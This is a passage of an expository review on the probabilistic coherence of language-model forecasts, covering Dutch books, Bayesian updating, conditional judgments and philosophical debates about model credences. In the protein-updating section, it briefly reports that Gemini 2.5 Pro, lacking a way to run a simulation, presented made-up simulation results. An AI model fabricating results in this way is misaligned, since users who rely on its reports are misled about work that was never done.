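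Andrews and Sarkar then added information or instructions to the prompt. One version gave how often past returns had fallen in each range. Another told the model to count those frequencies, use them as starting estimates and then apply its own judgement. Others named the company or added a headline about it published before the market closed. Incoherence fell in some of these cases. A table of frequencies could help simply because frequencies add up, so a model that copied them would be coherent without coordinating its answers.

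Irrelevant information made the forecasts less coherent. The researchers inserted one of seven short notes from the person asking for the forecast. At least six of them raised the profit significantly, including one about having had coffee that morning and one about a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases, up to tenfold, came from a note expressing optimism and one that gave a "gut" estimate of around 70% while admitting to knowing little about forecasting.

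A small shift in each forecast can produce an increase this large. Suppose the note pulls every forecast one twentieth of the way towards 70%, a change that a user who saw only one forecast would hardly notice. If the four ranges summed to 1 before, they now sum to 0.95 + 0.05 × 4 × 0.7 = 1.09. A bettor who sells the model a quarter of a ticket on each range at those prices is certain to gain 0.09/4 = 0.0225, about eleven times GPT-OSS-120B's original average.

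Some of the notes could be evidence, since an optimistic person may know something about the company. But the same note accompanied all 14 questions, so if it is evidence that the stock will rise, it should raise the probabilities of some ranges and lower others, and the new probabilities should still add up.

Random variation explains little of the model's incoherence. The researchers asked each question up to five times and averaged the answers before computing the profit. Averaging can cancel errors in opposite directions, and it can never make the profit larger than the average of the separate profits. It lowered the profit only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times.

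Asking several questions at once had a much larger effect, which depended on how the questions were related:

| Questions in one request | Effect on the profit, compared with one question at a time |
|---|---|
| An event and its complement | Significantly lower |
| Two events, neither of which contains the other | Significantly higher |
| All 14 events | Nearly zero, about what rounding would produce |

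The model can therefore give a coherent set of forecasts when it sees the whole set. The middle row shows that a second question alone doesn't improve coherence. The model may adjust each answer to the other question, which improves coherence only if the two answers must satisfy an obvious rule.

### What the score leaves out

All of these results come from stock returns, and nearly all the prompt experiments used one model, the most coherent of the 15. A note that raises a profit of 0.002 tenfold may have a different effect on a model that starts at 0.20. Models also give incoherent forecasts on other subjects. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built Dutch books from forecasting questions about politics, technology and society, such as whether a film would reach a given review score. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-32B on three rules: that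 the probabilities of exhaustive cases sum to 1, that an event is at least as likely as any part of it, and that two descriptions of one event get the same probability. When each question had its own chat, more than half of the scenarios were exploitable for almost every combination of model and rule. However, each rule had only ten scenarios, and the share of exploitable scenarios does not measure how large the violations were.

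*Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, reports the same kind of failure in common methods for measuring a model's confidence. On their benchmark, CoherenceBench, these methods systematically violated the conditions for coherent beliefs while appearing well calibrated.

The profit also depends on which events are included. Adding an event can raise the profit but not lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new ticket. Profits for two models are comparable only if both answered the same questions, and there is no natural threshold below which a model counts as coherent enough.

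Arbitrage profit measures the largest necessary correction and does not depend on how many forecasts need one. For example, suppose a model forecasts seven unrelated events and their complements. If one pair sums to 1.2 and the other six sum to 1, the profit is 0.1 per unit staked. If all seven pairs sum to 1.2, the profit is still 0.1, because the bettor gains nothing by spreading the stake across pairs. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) describes an alternative that adds up a loss for each event and finds the coherent set of forecasts with the smallest total. Such a measure would score the second case seven times as high as the first.

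A model can also score well by being overconfident. Answers of 0 and 1 are coherent if they respect logic, even when they are wrong. Dragonevskiy tested four open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on simple factual and fictional claims. The median profit within a single question format was 0.0001 for the largest, Qwen2.5-7B, but nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Its violations were concentrated where it was unsure. The median profit from bets on negations and paraphrases was between 0.43 and 0.48 for questions about mountain heights and river lengths, compared with zero for questions about capital cities.

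A calibrated forecaster can be incoherent, like the hypothetical Cora with her forecasts of rain, so the profit doesn't measure miscalibration either. But a calibrated forecaster's average answers must be coherent, because the average answer to each question equals how often that event happens, and frequencies always add up. Averages that remain incoherent over a large sample are therefore evidence of miscalibration, even if nobody knows the outcomes. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, used a more refined version of this argument to compute lower bounds on calibration error without outcomes. In a preregistered study of four predictors on two datasets, all seven confirmatory bounds were above zero, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. A bound of zero would have meant only that this method could not prove a predictor was miscalibrated, not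 that the predictor was calibrated.

Finally, nobody can place the bets, because a language model has no money and its users don't trade tickets with it. An arbitrage profit of 0.20 therefore doesn't mean that a user will lose 20 cents on the dollar. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) concludes that incoherence is "a warning rather than a verdict". It examines how a related kind of incoherence, a mismatch between a model's current predictions and those it expects to make after seeing more data, affects models that must choose which data to collect next. Greater incoherence made the choice more sensitive to which of several supposedly equivalent formulas the researchers used, but how much a different choice hurt the results depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

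Incoherent forecasts can cause harm even if nobody bets against them, when software combines them. Kato describes a help desk that sends a message to the billing department if the probability that it is a refund request exceeds a threshold, and to general support if the probability that it is some other request exceeds a threshold. If the software asks an incoherent model for each probability separately, it may send a message to both departments or to neither. The arbitrage profit indicates how inconsistent such answers can be, but the damage depends on the thresholds and on what happens to a misdirected message.

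### Whether separate sessions owe each other consistency

A defender of the models can object that most of these bets combine answers from separate sessions. A model normally has no memory of other sessions, so it cannot make its answers consistent across them. On this view, the answers are more like forecasts by several people with the same education than forecasts by one person, and a group is not irrational just because its members disagree. At least one developer has taken a similar position. According to Kato, the documentation for Jev, the commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, once included a question and its negation with separately given probabilities that summed to 1.19. It advised users not to expect separate answers to obey the rules of arithmetic. The developer later removed these examples.

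The results for joint questions partly support this objection. When Filbry and colleagues put all the related questions in one chat, the share of exploitable scenarios fell to 10% for Gemini and about 3% for Gemma. They conclude that models can apply the elementary rules of probability but have no persistent representation shared across conversations. The near-zero profit of GPT-OSS-120B on the full set of 14 questions fits this explanation.

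A second version of the objection is that the context of a question may be evidence. Dragonevskiy illustrates it with a model that learns from two groups of writers. One group asserts a claim, the other denies it, and each tends to write in its own style. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a higher probability when a question is written in the first group's style, for example 0.6 compared with 0.4 in the second group's style. Both figures are correct as predictions of what such writers would say. But a bettor can buy a ticket from the model for 40 cents using the second style, sell it back for 60 cents using the first, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

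Dragonevskiy replies that a user's choice of style, language or format for a question is not evidence about the answer. Training taught the model to predict what people write, but the user wants to know whether the claim is true. In the four open models, switching between a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English allowed an average sure profit of 0.021 to 0.151 per unit staked, depending on the model. Such figures require some caution, because an error in the readout can look like incoherence. Dragonevskiy had to discard the results of an earlier run because a lettered answer option began with the same token as the Russian word for "true", which reversed the model's apparent answers.

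This reply is stronger for the stock forecasts. In every request, the researchers gave the model the same returns, the same four ranges, and the same role as a forecaster, and changed only the event in question. They asked about all 14 events regardless of what the stock was likely to do, so their choice of question contained no information about the next day's return. Andrews accepts that a model may be inconsistent across roles, but argues that it should be consistent within one, and that contradictions caused by rewording a question should count against it.

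The objection affects what a failure means. Incoherence across sessions shows that no single probability measure fits the answers users receive. It does not prove that the model is unable to reason about probabilities, or that it contradicts itself within a conversation. Still, users often combine answers from different sessions. An analyst might ask about a recession on Monday and an interest-rate cut on Thursday, then use both numbers in the same plan.

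Asking all the related questions together helps only partly, because people rarely know in advance which questions are related. Filbry and colleagues suggest that AI systems for scientific research should keep an explicit record of their probabilities that people can inspect, and carry it from one conversation to the next.

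## Whether conditional judgments and updates fit together

Most of the tests so far ask about events whose logical relations are clear from the wording. But people's judgments often depend on something they can't observe. A doctor estimates a patient's risk by weighing possible diagnoses, and a reader judges a news report partly by how reliable its source seems. The law of total probability states how such judgments should relate to one another, and Bayes' rule states how they should change as evidence arrives. The best current models nearly satisfy both when the prompt supplies every number, but they do less well when they have to estimate the numbers themselves.

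### Two routes to one probability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this on seven models. The motivation was Scientist AI, a proposed system that would make predictions instead of pursuing goals. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. A careful source is right 85% of the time and a careless one 55%. The prompt gives the sources' track records but doesn't say which sources are careful. Potash asked five questions about the item in separate calls. The correct answers are:

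| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Will the plant close? | 0.307 |
| Is the Gazette, one of the three sources, careful? | 0.258 |
| Is the Gazette careless? | 0.742 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careful? | 0.114 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careless? | 0.374 |

The last four answers imply a probability of 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307 that the plant will close, which matches the direct answer. A model can pass the test with wrong answers, as long as its five numbers are consistent in this way.

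Suppose a model gets the last four right but answers 0.35 to the first question instead of 0.307, a gap of 0.043. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are −0.619 for 0.35 and −0.814 for 0.307, so the gap is 0.195. On this scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, Potash treats answers below 1% as 1% and answers above 99% as 99%.

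The items came from four families:

- reports from sources of unknown reliability, as in the textile example
- inspection logs, where the hidden state is which of three faults a machine has
- tables of counts, from which the model must predict the effect of an intervention
- claims made up of several linked sub-claims, with invented names so that models could not answer from memory

All families except the tables had two versions, one that stated every probability and one that used words such as "usually". Earlier tests of additivity listed the cases in the question, but here the model had to work out from the evidence how likely each hidden state was.

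### Results for seven models

Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts. The table leaves out the count tables:

| | Average gap, percentage points | Average gap, log-odds | Noise | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 |
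| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.1 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, but the data don't show which of those two is more coherent. Gemini's score depends on how Potash treated extreme answers. Its average gap rises from 0.26 to 0.37 when answers are limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

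The gaps were much larger on linked claims than on inspection logs, even when both were described only in words, so vague wording was not the main difficulty. Gemini's average gap was 0.075 on the logs and 0.64 on the claims, and Haiku's was 0.110 and 0.80. A linked claim is true only if every sub-claim is true, so the model has to combine more uncertain judgments. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied, as they would be if it overestimated the probability of conjunctions, but Gemini's tended to be lower.

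The models made almost no mistakes with the count tables. The exception involved a lab that had charged 196 of 300 batteries slowly, mostly ones from an older production line, and 67.35% of those 196 kept their capacity. Batteries from the older line did better under slow charging than those from the newer line, so only 60.5% would keep their capacity if the lab charged all 300 slowly. DeepSeek's answers about the two lines implied exactly 60.5%, but its direct answer was 67.35%, the rate among the batteries the lab had charged slowly. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging.

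Yamin and colleagues ran a similar test on medical cases with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They withheld one of a patient's attributes and asked for the probability of a condition. They then compared this answer with the average of the model's answers for each possible value of the attribute, weighted by the probability the model gave that value. Separate statistical estimates rarely agree perfectly, so the researchers used a standard statistical predictor, trained on the true probabilities, as a baseline. The language models were typically much less consistent than the baseline, and no model was best throughout. Models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities well did not necessarily do well on this test.

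### Noise and persistent incoherence

A gap can arise because a model's answers vary from call to call, or because they conflict in the same way every time. To separate the two, Potash asked some items in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The gap for item i in wording k is

rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ,

where μᵢ is the persistent gap and eᵢₖ is noise with variance σ². The variance among the three wordings gives an estimate of σ². Averaging the three gaps reduces the variance of the noise to σ²/3, so the square of the average gap, r̄ᵢ², overstates μᵢ² by σ²/3 on average. The persistent incoherence of a model is therefore

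√(mean of r̄ᵢ² − σ²/3),

or zero if the difference is negative.

For example, suppose every item produces gaps of 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The variance is 0.09 and the average gap is zero, so the persistent incoherence is zero. If the gaps are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the variance is still 0.09, but the average gap is 0.5 and the persistent incoherence is √(0.25 − 0.03), or about 0.47. Asking many more times and averaging the answers would remove nearly all of the gap in the first case but leave a gap of about 0.5 in the second.

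GLM and Gemini had the same average gap and similar noise, but Gemini's estimated persistent incoherence was more than twice GLM's. Averaging should therefore help GLM more, although the intervals overlap too much to be sure. DeepSeek's typical gap was only 0.013, but it was far off on a few items, whatever the wording.

The three wordings are very similar, and Potash collected only one answer to each. The noise therefore includes ordinary randomness as well as sensitivity to phrasing.

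A fixed correction would not remove a model's persistent incoherence, because this incoherence differs from item to item. The overall tendency of a model's direct answers to be too high or too low accounts for at most a sixth of its squared persistent incoherence, except in GLM, where the persistent incoherence is small.

### Inconsistency as a sign of error

Every item has a known correct answer, so Potash could compare incoherence with accuracy. Within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer. The rank correlation ranged from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When the gap was above 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1.

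Part of the link between incoherence and error is mechanical. If two estimates of the same probability differ by 0.5, at least one must be off by 0.25 or more. If the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, normally distributed and equally large, arithmetic alone would produce a correlation between 0.4 and 0.5. The observed correlations are therefore weak evidence of any further connection between incoherence and a model's reliability.

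The gap is still a useful warning, because anyone can calculate it without knowing the right answer. But it doesn't show which estimate to trust. When the gap was above 0.5, the indirect estimate was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini and 28% for Haiku.

Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps. The two most coherent models wrote the fewest reasoning tokens, though they differ from the others in many other ways. Hard questions could also lead to both longer reasoning and larger gaps, so Potash compared different wordings of the same question within each model. The models' correlations between reasoning length and gap size ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and none differed significantly from zero. This comparison covers only the natural variation in length at one reasoning setting, so it does not show that the models would do as well without reasoning.

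### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. It multiplies the earlier probability of each competing hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins. The prompt gave the probability of each protein and the distribution of its measurements. In one example, four proteins were equally likely at first, and the measurement was −1.47. The probability density of that result was 0.354 for one protein, 0.012 for another and practically zero for the other two. The first protein's probability should therefore be 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or about 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave the first protein 0.643 and the second 0.357. With reasoning, the model gave the correct values of 0.967 and 0.033.

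The full test had eight proteins, and each model chose up to six experiments to run. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent.

Reasoning was not enough when no formula gave the answer. In one such case, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly concluded that it needed a simulation, but it had no way to run one and reported made-up results. It gave a protein a probability of 0.847, when the correct value was 0.261. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and answered 0.266.

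All these updates took place within one conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to related forecasting questions in separate chats were much less orderly. These are examples from the three Dutch book scenarios:

| Rule | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | China does not: 88% |
| An event is at least as likely as any part of it | Nvidia's stock closes below $150 on some day in 2026: 80% | It closes below $140: 90% |
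| Two descriptions of one event get the same probability | At least 1,000 people die in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

At these prices, a bettor could buy a $1 ticket on the first Nvidia event for 80 cents and sell one on the second for 90 cents without risking a loss, because the first pays whenever the second does.

Smaller models also have trouble with evidence that arrives gradually. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at first, the probability of heads after h heads in t flips is (1 + h)/(2 + t), which is 0.75 after eight heads in ten flips. Smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. However, the researchers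 told the models to "Predict the next flip" and read the token probability of each option. A probability near 1 may therefore mean that the model clearly chose the better guess, not that it was overconfident about the coin.

In another task, the models had to work out which of four types a film viewer belonged to and predict that viewer's next rating. The researchers compared each model's probabilities with a Bayesian calculation and measured the share that was misplaced. For the viewer's type, this share fell from 61% in the smallest Qwen model to 47% in the largest, but for the predicted rating it rose from 37% to 66%. Larger models were thus better at identifying the viewer's type, but this did not lead to better probabilities for the rating, which depended on it. The readout could again be partly responsible, since a larger model may put nearly all its token probability on the most likely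 rating.

A model can also agree with Bayes' rule simply because its probabilities are extreme. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude updated roughly as their own stated probabilities required. But in one of its experiments, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, meaning that the model assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires certainty whatever the prior, so a model that always answers with near certainty will pass the test.

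### Confidence on questions with two steps

The product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), applies to questions that need two facts. To name the birthplace of a novel's author, a model must identify the author and then know where that person was born. If it is 80% confident about the author, and 70% confident about the birthplace assuming it has the right author, it should be 56% confident in the full answer.

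Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested the product rule on a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. The model's written confidence missed the rule by 0.060 on average, compared with 0.257 when confidence was measured by how many of 16 sampled answers agreed. The written numbers did better mainly because nearly all of them were close to 1, so their products were also close to 1. By the sampling measure, the model was also more confident in the full answer than in the second step alone on 31.0% of questions, although the second step is easier.

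These figures probably overstate the incoherence. Matta and colleagues always gave the model the correct answer to the first step, even if it had believed something else. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a French writer wrote the novel, but the real author is someone whose birthplace it doesn't know. It can coherently be 95% confident in "France" at first and much less confident in any birthplace after learning who the author is. Their test counts this as a violation.

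Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 also distorts the results, because it makes likely answers even more frequent. For one-word answers with two options, probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.56 become frequencies of about 0.94, 0.84 and 0.62. The original probabilities satisfy the product rule exactly, but the frequencies miss it by about 0.18. The effect on a model that reasons before answering is harder to predict.

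When Matta and colleagues asked a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to reason by adding "Let's think step by step" to its prompts, its average deviation from the product rule fell from 0.244 to 0.144.

### How stable a belief is

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) took probabilities from models' internal activations instead of their answers. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to estimate whether a statement is true, false or neither, and applied it to statements of the form "Given x, P" in 12 open models. They define the stability of a belief P as the share of statements x, among those the model does not disbelieve, for which the probability of P given x stays above the model's threshold for belief. A model might assign the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway"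 but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo less stable.

To check coherence, the researchers took three probabilities each for P, x and "Given x, P", and looked for a single joint distribution that could produce all nine. In every model and subject area, at most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent, but the nearest coherent set was usually close. The root-mean-square change needed per number was 0.015 for city locations, 0.052 for medicine uses and 0.062 for word definitions, though some individual numbers may have needed larger changes.

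The result also depends on using a logic in which "Given x, P" is neither true nor false if x is false. In this logic, the conditional statement can never be more probable than P alone, whereas an ordinary conditional probability can exceed the probability of P. A pair that fails this test may therefore still be consistent with the standard rules of probability.

Models' less stable beliefs tended to move more under pressure. Dies and colleagues matched beliefs with similar probabilities and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. On average, the model's support for the less stable belief moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was clearly above zero in only 11 and clearly in the opposite direction in one.

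### Why the results differ

Different scoring rules explain much of the apparent disagreement. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a failure, so missing by one percentage point counts the same as missing by 30. Potash measures the size of the gap, which was typically 0.3 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol. That is small enough for most uses but would still fail a test that allows no error. Dies and colleagues likewise found that almost no pairs were exactly coherent but most were close.

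Models that reason can apply the rules accurately in short problems that state every probability, as both Potash's inspection logs and the protein experiment show. Models are less consistent when they have to judge a patient or a world event from their own knowledge, when they have to combine several uncertain claims, and when they answer each question separately.

The findings on reasoning are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Filbry and colleagues found that turning reasoning on or off made a large difference. Potash compared longer and shorter reasoning in models that were already reasoning and detected no difference. Running Potash's questions on the same models with reasoning turned off would show how much their coherence depends on reasoning.

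## Whether incoherent outputs can still be credences

Incoherent answers don't show that a language model lacks credences. People's degrees of belief are incoherent too, and philosophers have developed ways to measure and reason about that incoherence. It is a harder problem when different readouts from the model disagree, because it's then unclear which number, if any, is the credence. Ambiguity aversion is a separate matter, since an agent can have beliefs that no single probability expresses.

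### What a credence would be

Mentalists hold that credences are real psychological states that combine with desires to cause behaviour. Behaviourists, following Savage, treat credences as a way of describing consistent choices, and nothing inside the agent has to correspond to them. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who report a model's confidence are generally referring literally to a mental state. These researchers rely on the model's own reports and on how often it repeats an answer, whereas a behaviourist would look for consistent choices. Many of them also want to train honest models, and worry that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model could have a confidence of its own that differs from the number it states.

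Keeling and Street consider two less literal readings of talk about a model's confidence. The first is that it's shorthand for next-token probabilities, but researchers also attribute confidence in claims about the world, such as who directed a film. The second is that it refers to useful scores that engineers can extract from a model, but that doesn't fit the stated aim of honesty.

If the claims are literal, they are all false unless models have credences. Keeling and Street think it plausible that they do, but find the evidence inconclusive. A model's statement that it is 75% sure is weak evidence, because the model was trained to reproduce human language. A better argument would be that credences best explain some ability of the model. For example, a model that moves through a simulated space by text commands and then describes the space may have degrees of confidence about its layout,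 but it may instead be relying on statistical patterns in language.

Deflationary views interpret a model's stated probabilities without attributing credences to it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use "bibliotechnism" for the idea that models resemble photocopiers or printing presses, which transmit information but create no new content. On this view, a written "70%" gets its meaning from the people who wrote the training text. They defend the idea by arguing that even new text can inherit its meaning from human text, but they also raise the problem that models sometimes seem to refer to things no human author has referred to. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe. A more practical deflationist can ignore questions of meaning and judge the number, like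 a credit score, by how well it predicts. Incoherence would then be a defect in the score rather than a sign of irrational beliefs.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Interpretationists attribute beliefs to whatever behaves as if it had them. Smolin and Wilder quote a version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Incoherent outputs seem to threaten this hypothesis because it assumes that the system is rational. Smolin and Wilder point out that people contradict themselves too, and propose measuring how much of a model's behaviour a belief can predict.

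Their statistical model applies this idea by inferring one hidden number per case from 16 outputs. The cases concerned whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. If its use were unrestricted, a single number could encode any behaviour, so the researchers required the chance of each action to rise steadily with it. They also predicted kinds of decision, such as bets, that they had left out when fitting the statistical model. For the most capable language models, these predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement.

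This is good evidence that strong models act on something like a degree of belief about a single event. It is weaker evidence about whether those degrees of belief are coherent with one another, because all three probability questions were about the same event, not its complement or its parts. A model that gave an event a probability of 0.7 and its complement 0.5 could still do well.

Smolin and Wilder suggest that even weaker models, whose decisions depended on the framing, have degrees of belief without holding them directly as probabilities.

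### Belief as an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's beliefs. A researcher can't pay a model for a good forecast, and it may not care about money anyway. But a researcher can inspect every activation inside it. They therefore look for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way in which the network marks a sentence as true, false or more or less likely, and uses the mark to decide what to write. Such a representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements:

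- Accuracy: it is mostly right about claims on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic or the probability axioms, and rewording a claim doesn't change it.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the model's output depends on it in the way that actions depend on beliefs.

None of these is enough alone. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that recognised true statements from a model's activations. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences. The probes had apparently found something that correlated with truth only in sentences without "not". Coherence alone is too weak because a representation of what is true in a particular novel could be perfectly coherent without being a belief about the real world.

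A researcher can test for use, meaning whether the model uses the activations that seem to encode truth, by altering them and checking whether its answers get worse. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran experiments of this kind. They also found that the direction in activation space that encodes truth can differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity.

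Some sceptics argue that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people track the truth in some domains. But Keeling and Street caution that a probe that predicts truth better than chance shows only that the activations contain information about truth. If a model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth, a probe could pick those up instead. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) therefore considers a model's dispositions to act as well as its internal representations.

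### Reading a credence from the word "yes"

A model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas credences concern whole claims. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a link between them. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", and let a(p) be the total probability of all replies that assent and d(p) the total for all that dissent. The model's credence is then

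cr(p) = a(p) / (a(p) + d(p)).

The first-token readout described earlier approximates this by counting only versions of "yes" and "no". How good the approximation is has to be tested for each model. The formula gives a credence for any claim, but it covers only beliefs that show in the model's answers, so it would fail for a model that lies.

This definition does not require cr(p) and cr(not p) to sum to 1. Hofweber and colleagues treat that requirement as a norm of rationality, which a believer can violate and still have credences. Qwen's first-token probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to 0.74 on average. If Qwen has beliefs at all, Hofweber and colleagues' account would count these probabilities as incoherent credences.

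Keeling and Street argue that formulas like this one fail, partly because they ignore replies such as "probably" and "unlikely". Hofweber and colleagues exclude those replies deliberately. They analyse "I am quite sure that p" as an assertion of p plus a comment on the speaker's own certainty. If the comment helped determine the credence, nobody could check whether the two matched. This analysis works for "quite sure" but less well for "probably". Suppose a model gives "probably" a probability of 0.80, "yes" 0.06 and "no" 0.02. The formula returns a credence of 0.75, based only on the 8% of probability assigned to "yes" and "no".

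Their other objection is harder to answer. A model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", though the questions mean the same thing. Fixing one wording makes the definition precise, but the choice of wording is arbitrary.

Similar doubts apply to the other readouts. Written numbers vary between replies, and the frequency of an answer depends on the temperature and on whether the sampler discards unlikely tokens. Discarding them can make almost any model look certain. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded would avoid the distortion, because it reproduces the distribution the model learned in training. Even then, they know of no mechanism that would make the frequencies reflect the model's credences.

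### Whether a model ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a language model can be irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, or whether the norms of rationality don't apply to it, as they don't apply to a toaster. They start from the idea that beliefs aim at truth, so a false belief is defective just because it is false. Imagining doesn't aim at truth, so someone who can't cook can imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake.

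If some training text asserts a claim and some denies it, a model that has only learned to predict text does its job by giving weight to both. Its internal states may represent the world, but their function is not to represent it truly, so Hofweber and colleagues conclude that they aren't beliefs and needn't be coherent. Training that rewards truthful answers can give the states that function, as can a connection to the world through a camera or training text that people chose because it is true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the objection that human raters reward what they believe to be true rather than what is true.

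An argument that James Joyce published in 1998 implies that a system that aims at truth should have coherent credences. Suppose the system gives a claim 0.6 and its negation 0.6. One of the two is true, so the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 either way. Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 would reduce the total to 0.50 either way. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are.

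The two aims make test results hard to interpret. When a model trained for truthfulness contradicts itself, it may be irrational, or it may be accurately reproducing contradictory text. Peter Hase and colleagues therefore trained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text in which they controlled the contradictions. Its probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was. Hofweber and colleagues take this as largely favourable to the idea that rational norms affect models, but a system that only predicted text would behave the same way. A stronger test would add training for truthfulness and check whether the model became more coherent than the text it was trained on.

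### Why incoherence does not rule out credences

The argument that models lack credences because their outputs are incoherent assumes that credences must obey the probability axioms, a standard by which people would have none either. In the study of the 2020 election, the sum of the average participant's probabilities for four exhaustive outcomes differed from 1 by 1.25. Herrmann and Levinstein say that people are coherent enough for the theory of belief to apply to them usefully, and that models should be held to the same standard. Dragonevskiy adds that because checking full coherence is NP-complete, any agent with limited computing power, human or machine, can be coherent only to a degree.

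A weaker version of the argument survives. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis held that nobody can make sense of a subject's beliefs unless they largely fit together. If someone said that the cup was to the right of the dog and denied that the dog was to the left of the cup, listeners would doubt that the person understood the words. But beliefs can fit together to different degrees, so the force of this version depends on how incoherent the subject is.

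In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Julia Staffel develops the idea of degrees of incoherence and argues that imperfect thinkers should try to approximate ideal rationality. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, summarises the thesis as the claim that more rational thinkers enjoy more of the benefits of rationality. Staffel supports it by showing that a thinker with incoherent credences can always move them towards coherence in some way that is guaranteed to make them more accurate and less open to Dutch books. If the thinker above changes both credences from 0.6 to 0.55, the total squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.505, and the sure loss on a pair of $1 tickets falls from 20 cents to 10. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, argues that the strategy needs a small amendment. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, ask how an incoherent agent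 should learn from evidence, since the standard rule is not defined for such an agent.

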